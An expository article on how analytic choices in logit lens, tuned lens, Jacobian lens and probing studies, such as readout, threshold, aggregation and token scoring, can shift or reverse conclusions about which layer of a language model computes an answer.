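# Analytic flexibility in logit lens and layerwise probing conclusions

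## How lenses and probes read a model's layers, and what the analyst decides

A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and much interpretability research examines the model's state partway through. Researchers convert the numbers that a middle layer produces into something a person can read, then report a finding about depth, such as that the model reaches its answer at layer 20 or that it processes grammar before meaning. To get from the numbers to the finding, they make several choices that the data do not determine. This range of defensible ways to analyse the same data is called analytic flexibility. A different choice has reversed the finding in some published cases and made little difference in others.

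### The residual stream and the unembedding

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this vector as a stream that runs through the network. Each layer reads it, computes an update (partly from the streams at earlier positions) and adds the update back in. Hence the name residual stream. Write h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ. Because layers only ever add, the last vector is

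h_final = h_ℓ + the sum of all updates from the layers after ℓ

After the last layer, the model normalizes h_final, which rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

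### Four readouts

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist noticed in 2020 that nothing prevents anyone from applying that last step early. The post, *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's vectors from the middle of the network, treated them as if they were final, and printed the tokens that came out. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later ones gave shallow guesses of the right part of speech, and by the middle the model often had a decent guess that the remaining layers refined. This is the logit lens:

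softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens sets every later update in the sum above to zero. It has no parameters to fit, and it works to the extent that all layers write in the same coordinates. Residual connections encourage this but don't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would produce gibberish.

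Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out to repair two faults. The later updates do not average to zero, and the coordinates drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens gives each layer a constant vector b_ℓ for the first fault and a matrix A_ℓ for the second:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

To train a tuned lens, researchers freeze the model and fit A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average of KL(p_final ‖ p_ℓ), where p_final is the model's own output distribution and p_ℓ is the lens's. The KL divergence measures how poorly p_ℓ approximates p_final. The lens is therefore trained to predict the model's final output from layer ℓ.

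The Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how much each component of the final vector moves when someone nudges each component of h_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it from a position t to every position t′ at or after t, then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

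J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging separates what a vector generally disposes the model to say, now or some tokens later, from what the vector does in one context.

A probe drops the vocabulary altogether. The researcher supplies labels (this word is a noun, this statement is false) and trains a classifier on the frozen activations. In the linear form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give,

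ŷ = g(W_probe h_ℓ + b_probe)

where g is a softmax if the labels are categories. High accuracy on new examples means that a linear map can recover the property from that layer.

All four readouts may detect information in a layer that no later layer uses, which Barez and colleagues call "leftover" material. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between represented and used information one of its principles. Saying that "the model settles on its answer" therefore claims more than a readout can show.

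### From an activation to a sentence

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make a claim of this kind in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They report that models answering multiple-choice questions commit to an answer at a fixed layer. In a Qwen model this is layer 25 on all four question sets, and in a Llama model it is layer 18 on three sets and layer 23 on the fourth. They describe their procedure in enough detail to show every decision between the activations and the stated conclusion.

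| Decision | What Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal chose | Another option one could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Logit lens with the final normalization | Tuned lens, Jacobian lens or probe |
| Token position | The last position | The end of the question, before the options |
| Target tokens | Only the option letters | The whole vocabulary |
| Score | Rank among the four letters | Probability, or rank in the whole vocabulary |
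| Threshold | None: the steepest one-layer improvement in rank marks the spot | The first layer at which the answer ranks first and stays there |
| Aggregation | Average the ranks over 100 questions, then find the layer | Find the layer for each question, then average |
| Layer reported | A single layer number | A range of layers, or a share of total depth |

A complete set of such choices is a specification. Four readouts and two options at each of the other six steps already give 4 × 2⁶ = 256 specifications for one claim about one model.

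The term "logit lens" in the first row covers several procedures. The 2020 post normalized the vectors but left out the learned scaling that follows. Barez and colleagues give the formula without normalization. A Jacobian lens has its own fitting procedure, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes one that uses 1,000 prompts from WikiText-103, each 128 tokens long, and skips the first 16 positions. Different lenses can also give different results for the same activations. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent words dominated the early layers under the tuned lens but were a minority under the logit lens.

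The analyst decides which tokens to score, and this matters when a model's top token is not one of the permitted answers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories that end "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", with fourteen relation words as the permitted answers. They scored each layer twice, once by the top token in the whole vocabulary and once by the top token among the fourteen. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy at intermediate layers but fell to 10 percent at the last, where its top token was often a blank line, perhaps because the prompts lacked its expected format. A score restricted to the fourteen words cannot detect these blank lines. When an answer spans several tokens, the analyst must also choose which to track, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the first.

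That paper also illustrates how much the choice of score matters. Its probability curves lie near zero through layer 21 of 28, and it describes the model as not yet having "decided". That may be right, but a token can climb from rank 40,000 to rank 50 while its probability stays close to zero, and a plot of ranks would then show steady progress over the same layers. Nostalgebraist had already plotted one set of activations by top guess, rank and KL divergence, and called the top guess alone a reductive view.

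The threshold, or the rule used in its place, determines what counts as "settled." The steepest-improvement rule picks the layer where the answer's rank improves most, regardless of the rank it reaches. On one question set, the letter that Llama eventually chose went from an average rank of 2.72 before layer 18 to 1.97 after it, which is still only second place on average. An analyst who required first place would have named a later layer. (Read literally, the printed formula picks the layer where the rank worsens fastest, but the text makes clear that the authors mean the opposite.) The threshold also matters when accuracy rises gradually. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), logit lens accuracy on an introspection task is 28 percent at layer 4, reaches 60 percent by layer 12 and levels off at 72 percent by layer 20. Both "by layer 12" and "by layer 20" would be fair summaries, depending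 on how much accuracy a reader requires. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds of this sort in their own evaluation framework may have no theoretical grounding.

The reported layer depends on how an analyst aggregates results across prompts, and averaging can give a layer at which no prediction settles. Suppose a model's prediction settles at layer 10 for half the prompts and at layer 30 for the other half. An analyst who averages these layers reports layer 20. An analyst who reports the first layer by which at least 50 percent of the predictions have settled gets layer 10, and raising that threshold to 90 percent gives layer 30.

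The analyst's last decision is how to report the layer number. Even a flat curve has a maximum. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports a logit lens score that is level from layer 0 to layer 33 in one Qwen model, so its peak at layer 2 "carries no information about depth". Layer numbering also varies. Gurnee and colleagues rescale layers to run from 0 to 100, so "layer 20" means a fifth of the way through the model.

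### Flexibility, reversal and what they are not

Changing a specification nearly always changes some number, which is not a problem in itself. A reversal is a stronger change, in which the sign, order or presence of an effect depends on which defensible choice the analyst makes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a harmless dependence, where the effect changed in size but not direction. Tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, by a factor of 5.4 under the strictest cutoff for which neurons count and 1.4 under the loosest.

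*Silent Dissent* (2026) studies whether the activations of AI agents that give in to a majority still carry the premise the agents gave up. As a robustness check, the paper dropped its rank threshold and compared ranks directly. The Jacobian lens still ranked the abandoned premise above a control in all four models. But a second finding, that the Jacobian lens shows the premise better than the logit lens does, held in only two models. It vanished in a third and reversed slightly in the fourth, Gemma.

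Only defensible alternatives count, so a bad analysis is not evidence against a result. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* first aimed its lens at the model's last state, found that this failed as a readout on both looped models, and chose other targets. The failed version is not a defensible alternative because it was a mistake that the paper corrected.

Results also vary for reasons unrelated to analytic choices. Training a probe from different random starting weights, or averaging over a different hundred prompts, gives a slightly different curve. For this reason, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat interpretability results as estimates with a variance and warn against relying on unstable single values. Using more seeds and prompts reduces that variance, but it would not resolve the disagreement in the invented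 model above, where the different analytic choices would still yield layers 10, 20 and 30 on a million prompts.

In analytic flexibility, the conclusion changes even though the model, the prompts and the activations stay fixed. A finding that fails to carry over to another model is therefore also a separate issue. For example, the same rule places the decision layer at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama, which is a difference between the models. Such differences are a reason to test more models, but researchers often don't. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that most circuit analysis, the search for the components behind a behaviour, studies a single model and often a single checkpoint from its training.

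### The garden of forking paths

Analysts can reach false findings through such choices without acting in bad faith. Psychologists call running many analyses and reporting the significant ones p-hacking. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they and their colleagues used to think it "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk", until simulations changed their minds. For *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), they generated data with no effect in it and let an imaginary researcher choose between outcome measures, add ten observations per group, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each freedom alone raised the rate of false findings from the nominal 5 percent to between 7.7 and 12.6 percent, and all four together raised it to 61 percent. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn blamed ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a result,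 not malice.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ the analytic choices and T the resulting test. A preregistered study computes T(y; φ) with φ fixed in advance, and a fishing expedition computes many tests and reports the best. They think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is common, in which the researcher runs one sensible analysis but would have run another sensible one had the data looked different. Layerwise work gives analysts many chances to do this. For example, an analyst who sees that a curve rises above the threshold at layer 12, drops, and returns at layer 20 may reasonably decide that a signal has to persist for three layers before it counts, but would not have considered that rule if the curve had been smoother.

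The parallel with psychology is imperfect. Gelman and Loken expect analytic flexibility to cause little trouble when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Layerwise studies can often meet all three conditions, since activations are easy to collect, but the analyst still has to choose between a threshold of 50 percent and one of 90 percent.

### Conventions and changes of question

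Some analytic choices are conventions, such as whether to require 70 or 75 percent accuracy before saying a signal has appeared, or which thousand prompts to use for an averaged Jacobian. A conclusion should not depend on such choices, and it deserves some trust if it holds when they vary. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of contexts in their average, among other things, and found their qualitative results robust. Analysts can also run every defensible specification and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis.

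Other choices change the research question. Curth and colleagues considered the tuned lens but decided against it, because it estimates what the residual stream will become after further processing. They wanted to know how close the stream already is to a state from which the output layer can read the answer. A model could pass the tuned lens's test at layer 12 and the logit lens's at layer 20 without contradiction. Restricting the target tokens also changes the question, since a model can prefer an answer among the fourteen many layers before it would output that answer.

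One way to tell the two kinds of choice apart is to write out the finding in full under each option. If the same sentence fits both, the choice is a convention, and disagreement between the options counts against the claim. If the sentence has to change, both versions may be true, and the paper should state each separately. The distinction is not always sharp. As a rank cutoff is raised from 1 to 100, the claim changes from "this is the model's top prediction" to "this is among the model's top 100 predictions", with no clear point at which the choice stops being a convention. A short statement such as "the model settles on its answer at layer 20" could describe either claim.

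## When the choice of lens changes the conclusion

Lenses disagree about the layer at which a prediction appears mainly because they treat the skipped layers differently. The logit lens gives sensible output only if a middle layer already uses the same coordinates as the last one, so it tends to show a prediction late. The tuned lens corrects for differences in coordinates, but researchers train it to predict the final output, which it can do before the model has finished computing the answer, so it tends to show a prediction early.

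### Drift and early answers

If a model represents the upcoming word *Paris* with one direction at layer 10 and later layers rotate that direction, the logit lens gives a different word at layer 10, even though the information is there. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. They measured it in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrix of the residual stream (a record of how its components vary together) between every pair of layers. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. They saw this pattern only after removing two components with enormous variance, which first appear at layer 4.

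How much drift matters depends on the model. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. Running the model's last layer before the unembedding helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next word. An analyst who treated these outputs as the model's actual predictions would conclude that BLOOM starts predicting much later than GPT-2, when the two may differ only in the coordinates their layers use.

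The logit lens is also biased. An unbiased lens would give each token the same probability as the model's output does, averaged over many positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differs from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. Because the lens's bias is so large, the curve for a token whose probability it overestimates will usually fall with depth on any prompt, and an analyst could mistake the fall for a change in the model's prediction.

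The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and it predicted text better in all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested. A map trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, but less well the more the layers' covariance matrices differed (the rank correlation between similarity and the loss in performance was −0.78). This suggests that the maps correct for drift.

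Predicting the output well is a poor test of whether a lens shows when the model reaches its answer, though. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, and a middle layer represents Japan but not yet the yen. In a tuned lens's training data, vectors that represent Japan in a question about money usually lead to *yen*, so the lens's affine map can learn the association and give *yen* at that layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues criticized tuned lenses because they can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. Their Jacobian lens avoids this kind of training. The logit lens has the opposite fault by the Jacobian lens's standard, since it assumes that later layers pass every change through unaltered.

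Belrose and colleagues offer a partial defence of the tuned lens. They train it on the model's own output rather than on correct answers, so training does not reward it for learning anything the model has not learned. They also found that removing the directions with the most influence on the lens had a disproportionate effect on the model's output. Both points support the view that the lens reads features the model uses, but they do not show that the model has already turned those features into an answer at the layer in question.

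Training a lens may also affect which words appear in early layers. If a layer carries almost no information about the next word, the map with the lowest KL divergence outputs the model's average distribution, in which frequent words dominate. That could be why frequent words dominated the early layers only under the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. The paper explains the rarer words under the logit lens by the size of their category, which holds tens of thousands of tokens, far more than any other. A readout that picked tokens nearly at random would usually pick one from that category.

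### Lens profiles against causal profiles

Changing the model at a given layer can help settle which lens to believe. Pettyjohn and colleagues did this with questions that need two steps of reasoning. Each question had an implicit version, which left the model to recall an intermediate fact, and an explicit version, which stated it. They subtracted the implicit prompt's vector from the explicit prompt's vector at layer ℓ, multiplied the difference by a strength τ, and added it back while the model processed the implicit prompt. The model's final probability for the right answer, E_ℓ, shows how much an injection at that layer helps. The causal profile is E_ℓ plotted over all layers.

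Each lens supplies a rival profile without any injection:

Δ_ℓ = P_lens(answer | explicit vector at ℓ) − P_lens(answer | implicit vector at ℓ)

The lens predicts that injection will work best at the layer with the largest Δ_ℓ. Pettyjohn and colleagues scored that layer by the share of the achievable gain that injecting there produced, (E_ℓ − P₀) / (E_best − P₀), where P₀ is the probability without injection.

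They compared the logit lens and a standard tuned lens with two smaller tuned lenses, which restrict the trained matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction. One of these learns only from the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities, and the other also learns from a random sample of the remaining vocabulary. The standard tuned lens was too large to train for the 70B model.

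| Model and strength | Best layer | Logit lens | Standard tuned lens | Low-rank, top tokens | Low-rank, top tokens and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, τ = 2 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 82% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, τ = 4 | 17 | 34% | 59% | 34% | 61% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, τ = 2 | 78 | 95% | n/a | n/a | 100% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, τ = 4 | 77 | 66% | n/a | n/a | 82% |

In both LLaMA models, the logit lens profile rises all the way to the end, so choosing a layer by the lens always gives the last one (31 in the 8B model, 79 in the 70B model). This likely follows from the definition of Δ_ℓ. Near the end of the network, the logit lens gives almost the model's own output, so the gap there is close to the real difference between the two prompts, about 4 percentage points in the 8B model and 8 in the 70B model. Layer 19 would be chosen only if its gap were larger. If drift keeps the answer's probability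 near zero in the middle layers for both prompts, the gap at layer 19 stays small however much the explicit prompt has changed the vector.

Pettyjohn and colleagues describe this failure as specific to scale because the logit lens picked an effective layer in GPT-2, but that result comes from a separate set of hand-written prompts. On the two-step questions in the table, GPT-2 gave the right answer a slightly lower probability when the prompt stated the missing fact, so there was no useful difference to inject. Size alone is also a doubtful explanation, because GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in many other ways, and Belrose and colleagues saw the logit lens fail in OPT 125M, which is about as small as the GPT-2 that Pettyjohn and colleagues used.

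The table also doesn't show that trained lenses are always better. At τ = 2, injecting at the last layer works better than injecting at layer 22, the layer selected with the standard tuned lens. At τ = 1, the last layer is the best place to inject, and the layers selected with each lens all give at least 80 percent of the gain. The logit lens leads to a bad choice of layer only when the injection is stronger than the natural difference between the prompts, a limit that Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge. The selected layer can also depend on the random seed. Across three seeds on the 8B model, the standard tuned lens selected layers 22, 24 and 31, while the low-rank lens with sampling always selected 18 or 19.

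A different intervention, steering, favours the logit lens. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some output, and it works better at some layers than at others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for the best one in each of five families of tasks, then checked whether a lens-based score peaked there. The logit lens found the best layer or came close in four families, and the tuned lens matched it in one. On analogies, the logit lens picked the best layer, 24, while the tuned lens picked layer 21, where steering had only 8 percent of the effect. The paper attributes this to the logit lens measuring "exactly what the steering mechanism uses". The tuned lens translates a layer's contents before decoding them, so it can score well at a layer where steering, which includes no such translation, works poorly.

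### Disagreements about where and when

The choice of lens can also change broad descriptions of a network. Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for toxic vocabulary in attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They decoded each head's output on 200 toxic prompts and counted the toxic words among its top 50 tokens. In LLaMA-3-70B, using the low-rank lens with sampling, they found 72 times as many toxic words in the second half of the layers as in the first, which suggests that toxic vocabulary belongs to the late layers. Using the logit lens, they found 1.1 times as many, which suggests that it is spread almost evenly.

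A narrower conclusion from the same data held under both lenses, which identified the same five heads as the strongest in the 70B model. Their rankings of all the heads were nearly unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.02), but most heads carry little toxic signal, so their order is mostly noise. The overall correlation is therefore a poor measure of agreement on the strongest heads.

Conclusions about timing on individual prompts are more sensitive to the choice of lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues defined prediction depth as the layer from which a lens's top token matches the model's final choice and continues to match it. In GPT-2, where the logit lens is supposed to work, the logit lens and tuned lens gave depths within one layer of each other on 45 percent of examples, and the rank correlation between their depths was −0.08. An analyst who sorted prompts by whether GPT-2 resolves them early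 or late would get unrelated lists from the two lenses.

Even two trained lenses can disagree about the layer at which predictions settle on the final answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this happened four to five layers earlier, on average, with the standard tuned lens than with the low-rank ones. If a paper reports only that it used "a tuned lens", its result could therefore shift by that much depending on the variant.

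### Conclusions that survived a change of lens

The general shape of a depth curve can be more stable than the timing on individual prompts. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, compared the lenses on the smallest GPT-2, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The share of tokens that each lens predicted correctly rose with depth under both:

| Layer (counted from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
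| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Balogh divides the rise into a slow start, a steep stretch at layers 7 to 9 and a terminal phase, and reports that both lenses confirm this. The lenses agree on the rise and on where it steepens, but where the steep stretch ends is less certain. Under the tuned lens, accuracy gains 5.3 points per layer from layer 7 to layer 9, then only 2.4 and 1.7 points in the last two layers. Under the logit lens, it gains 6.2 points per layer and then 4.9 and 4.6, which looks more like a steep stretch that continues to the end. The layer where accuracy crosses a fixed threshold also depends on the lens. Accuracy first passes 10 percent at layer 2 under the tuned lens and at layer 6 under the logit lens, a third of the network later.

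Attempts to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, produced a finding that held in a later test, although the ranking of the lenses did not. Belrose and colleagues had shown that a tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions could expose such attacks, often almost perfectly and much better than the logit lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and the two LLaMA models. On the five tasks where the original detector had been nearly perfect, the logit lens now scored at least 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens's earlier advantage was specific to Pythia. The choice of lens still mattered on some harder tasks. On one set of science questions, the low-rank lens scored 0.80 in the 70B model and the logit lens scored 0.68.

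Weaker checks are common. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help explain a closed one, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The paper calls this check exploratory because it used one seed and a sparse set of layers. The check could have revealed a complete reversal, but probably not a shift of a few layers.

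### Choices inside the Jacobian lens

An analyst who has chosen the Jacobian lens still has to decide which texts to average the Jacobian over and how precisely to approximate it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested such decisions for a stability score they built on the lens. They asked a model for the same fact in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, took the vector at the last input token, and multiplied it by the averaged Jacobian. The score is high if the results for one fact vary little between versions compared with the distance between results for different facts. They then changed one step at a time and correlated the new scores with the old.

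| What Shi and colleagues changed | Rank correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|
| Texts used to average the Jacobian | 0.964 to 0.990 |
| Rank of the approximated matrix (64 to 512) | 0.903 to 0.991 |
| No Jacobian: raw vectors or their principal components | 0.373 to 0.780 |
| Average over the question's tokens, not the last token | 0.161 to 0.561 |

Details of how the lens was built hardly mattered, but dropping the lens or moving the point of measurement did. The logit lens also works from the raw vectors but then converts them into vocabulary, so the third row includes something close to a switch from the Jacobian lens to the logit lens. In a separate comparison, that switch preserved the stability ranking of individual facts fairly well (0.82) but changed the ranking of the 16 models under study much more (0.47), so a conclusion that one model is more stable than another would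 often not survive it.

These correlations are for a summary score, so the top two rows don't show that findings about individual tokens are equally safe. A slightly different Jacobian could leave the distances between vectors almost unchanged and still swap the first and second tokens in a readout. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the final token's vector is the state from which the model begins its answer, while an average over the question includes states from before the model had read all of it. Shi and colleagues treat the position as part of the score's definition, which is reasonable as long as the position is stated with the claim.

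### Rival measures and different measures

The lenses measure different things. The logit lens tests whether the output layer could already decode an answer from the vector, the tuned lens tests whether the model's eventual answer can be predicted from it, and the Jacobian lens shows which tokens the vector makes more likely on average. All three can therefore be right about the same layer while giving different words. The logit lens fails on BLOOM only as a measure of what the model has computed so far. It correctly shows that BLOOM's output layer could not decode a sensible prediction from the vectors tested.

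The logit lens and the tuned lens can contradict each other when a paper makes a claim about the model itself rather than about what one lens shows, such as that the model "has the answer" at layer 20 or that one kind of word takes longer than another. How much a disagreement matters depends on the claim. The layer at which an answer appears should be expected to change with the lens, because drift makes it appear later under the logit lens and training makes it appear earlier under the tuned lens, so a layer number means little unless the paper names the lens. For a comparison within one model, such as between rare and frequent words, the order should be the same under either lens if drift delays both groups about equally, and a reversal would be evidence against the claim. This reasoning fails if a lens treats the two groups unequally, as it might with English and Chinese words, which is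 a problem in the debate over whether multilingual models work in English.

Interventions don't identify a single correct lens either, because different interventions test different things. Results from strong injections in LLaMA favoured a trained lens, while results from steering in Gemma favoured the logit lens. A researcher who wants to know where to steer has good reason to prefer the lens that predicts steering, but its success there does not show that it also correctly identifies the layer at which the model computes something.

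## Thresholds, onset layers and crossover layers

A lens or probe gives a curve with one score per layer, but most papers report a single layer number. Analysts need a rule to reduce the curve to that number, and common rules can put the same two signals in opposite orders.

### Turning a curve into a layer

The simplest rule, first exceedance, picks the first layer ℓ at which the score s_ℓ reaches a fixed threshold τ. A rank cutoff such as "in the top 50" is also a threshold, with low ranks counting as high scores. A persistence rule also requires the score to stay at or above τ for p layers in a row. Other rules set the threshold relative to the score curve, as a fraction of its peak or of its rise from the first layer to the peak.

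Suppose that signal A starts early but never gets far, while signal B starts late and climbs steeply. Over layers 1 to 8, their scores are:

A = .05 .15 .25 .30 .35 .40 .45 .50

B = .02 .03 .05 .20 .60 .80 .85 .90

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exceedance, τ = 0.1 | min{ℓ : s_ℓ ≥ τ} | 2 | 4 |
| First exceedance, τ = 0.5 | min{ℓ : s_ℓ ≥ τ} | 8 | 5 |
| Persistence, τ = 0.5, p = 3 | min{ℓ : s_ℓ, s_ℓ+1, s_ℓ+2 ≥ τ} | none | 5 |
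| 90% of peak | min{ℓ : s_ℓ ≥ 0.9 max s} | 7 | 7 |
| 90% of gain | min{ℓ : s_ℓ ≥ s_1 + 0.9(max s − s_1)} | 8 | 7 |
| Maximum | argmax s_ℓ | 8 | 8 |

A reaches a threshold of 0.1 before B does, but B reaches 0.5 first. They reach 90 percent of peak at the same layer, but B reaches 85 and 92 percent one layer earlier than A. The crossover layer, the first at which B exceeds A, is layer 5. An analyst could truthfully report any of these results.

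Stabilization depth is another name for the prediction depth that Pettyjohn and colleagues used to compare lenses. With ŷ_ℓ as the top prediction at layer ℓ and L as the last layer, its formula is:

min{ℓ : ŷ_k = ŷ_L for every k ≥ ℓ}

### When the threshold can change the order

If A scores at least as high as B at every layer, no shared threshold can give B an earlier onset than A, although some may produce a tie. A reaches the threshold at every layer where B does. A persistence rule doesn't change this result, because any run of layers above the threshold for B is also above it for A.

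If neither curve stays on top, the order may depend on the threshold. First exceedance depends only on the highest score so far, M(ℓ) = max(s_1, …, s_ℓ). A has the earlier onset at threshold τ exactly when some layer satisfies

M_A(ℓ) ≥ τ > M_B(ℓ)

The order can therefore reverse only if M_A is higher at one layer and M_B at another. If the curves never fall, they must cross for this to happen. In the example, they cross between layers 4 and 5. A comes first for thresholds above .02 and up to .30, the two tie for thresholds above .30 and up to .35, and B comes first at every higher threshold. Curves that fall can cross without a reversal. If A rose quickly to .80 and then fell below B, which rose slowly to .60, no threshold would put B first.

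If curve A is at or above curve B at every layer, A reaches any shared threshold no later than B. An analyst can check this on a plot before picking a threshold. Rules based on a fraction of peak can set a different threshold for each curve, so the analyst needs to compare the curves after dividing each by its own peak. If B were exactly half of A at every layer, the two would always tie under such a rule, but many fixed thresholds would make A appear earlier even though the curves differ only in strength.

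A difference in strength between two signals can look like a difference in timing. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measure this confound by simulating pairs of signals that start at the same layer and differ only in strength. They would count a delay in real data as a difference in timing only if it exceeded the delay in the simulation.

The confound could affect *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), which projects each layer's vector onto a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. The paper defines onset as the first layer above a 90th-percentile threshold and reports onset near layer 7 for jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Stereotypes might project more weakly and therefore cross the threshold later. The paper's sensitivity check measures how the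 harm detector's accuracy changes with the threshold, but it doesn't show whether the onset layers would change too.

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares when probes can detect a misconception with when they can detect correctness, using four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Misconceptions become detectable first in all six models at thresholds up to 0.8. The order weakens only at 0.9, very close to the peak, and only on one of the two datasets. This is good evidence that the order is not an artefact of the threshold. It is less clear that the correctness curves have an onset worth comparing. On the other dataset, they stay near chance for most of the network, and in one model they never exceed chance, so the paper leaves that onset undefined.

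### An order of stages that rests on two cutoffs

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that the layer where a probe reads an emotion best in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is not the best layer for steering the model towards that emotion. The model has 28 layers and takes text, audio and images. Steering worked best at layer 19, the probe reached 95 percent of its peak accuracy at layer 20, and the word for the emotion first entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at a median of layer 23 across 90 runs. They explain the gap by this order, proposing that steering works best once the representation is stable but before the model has selected a word.

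The sections that present these results report no tests of alternatives to the 95 percent and top-50 thresholds, but the published curves show what some alternatives would do. The top-50 result looks robust to the choice of cutoff. The emotion word's median rank stays around 10,000 through layer 22 and is 2 or better at layer 23, so a top-10 cutoff should also give layer 23, and a top-1,000 cutoff probably would too.

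The probe cutoff matters much more. Probe accuracy peaks at layer 27, so an analyst who used the peak instead of the 95 percent cutoff would place the probe stage four layers after the top-50 stage rather than three layers before it. Using the peak is plausible, since Wang and colleagues use layer 27 for the probe in their main comparison. They had also preregistered the hypothesis that the word enters the top 50 before the probe saturates. They rejected it because the word enters the top 50 at layer 23 and the probe reaches the cutoff at layer 20, but they would have accepted it if they had used peak accuracy. A cutoff below 95 percent can only move the probe stage earlier, and moving it two layers earlier would put it before the steering peak.

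The steering peak also varies with steering strength. Elsewhere in the paper, it is at layer 18 at one strength and layer 20 at a higher one. Layer 20 is also where the probe stage falls, while layer 18 is five layers from the top-50 stage and so fails another preregistered test, which allowed a gap of at most four layers.

The advice not to steer at the layer where a probe performs best does not depend on any of these cutoffs. Steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the joy score of the generated text by 0.02, about as much as steering in a random direction, while steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. The confidence interval for the layer 18 effect just includes zero, but a sweep of all 28 layers also found the strongest effects between layers 17 and 20. The advice therefore has better support than the account of stages.

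### Flat curves and gradual crossovers

Finding the layer with the highest score requires no threshold, but that layer means nothing when the curve is flat, like the logit lens curve in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, which peaks at layer 2. If the true score is the same at 34 layers and each measurement adds a little independent noise, each layer has a 1 in 34 chance of scoring highest. A threshold doesn't help with a flat curve either, because one just below the plateau selects the first layer and one just above it selects none.

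Plateaus also occur in informative curves. In the same paper, probes that predict an agent's next move in GPT-OSS-20B do about equally well from layer 11 to layer 20. The best linear probe, at layer 17, scored 0.818, and the one at layer 15 scored 0.800. That gap was larger than the variation between random seeds, so layer 17 may really be slightly better. Even so, "layers 11 to 20" describes the result better than "layer 17". Picking the best layer from many noisy scores also inflates the reported score.

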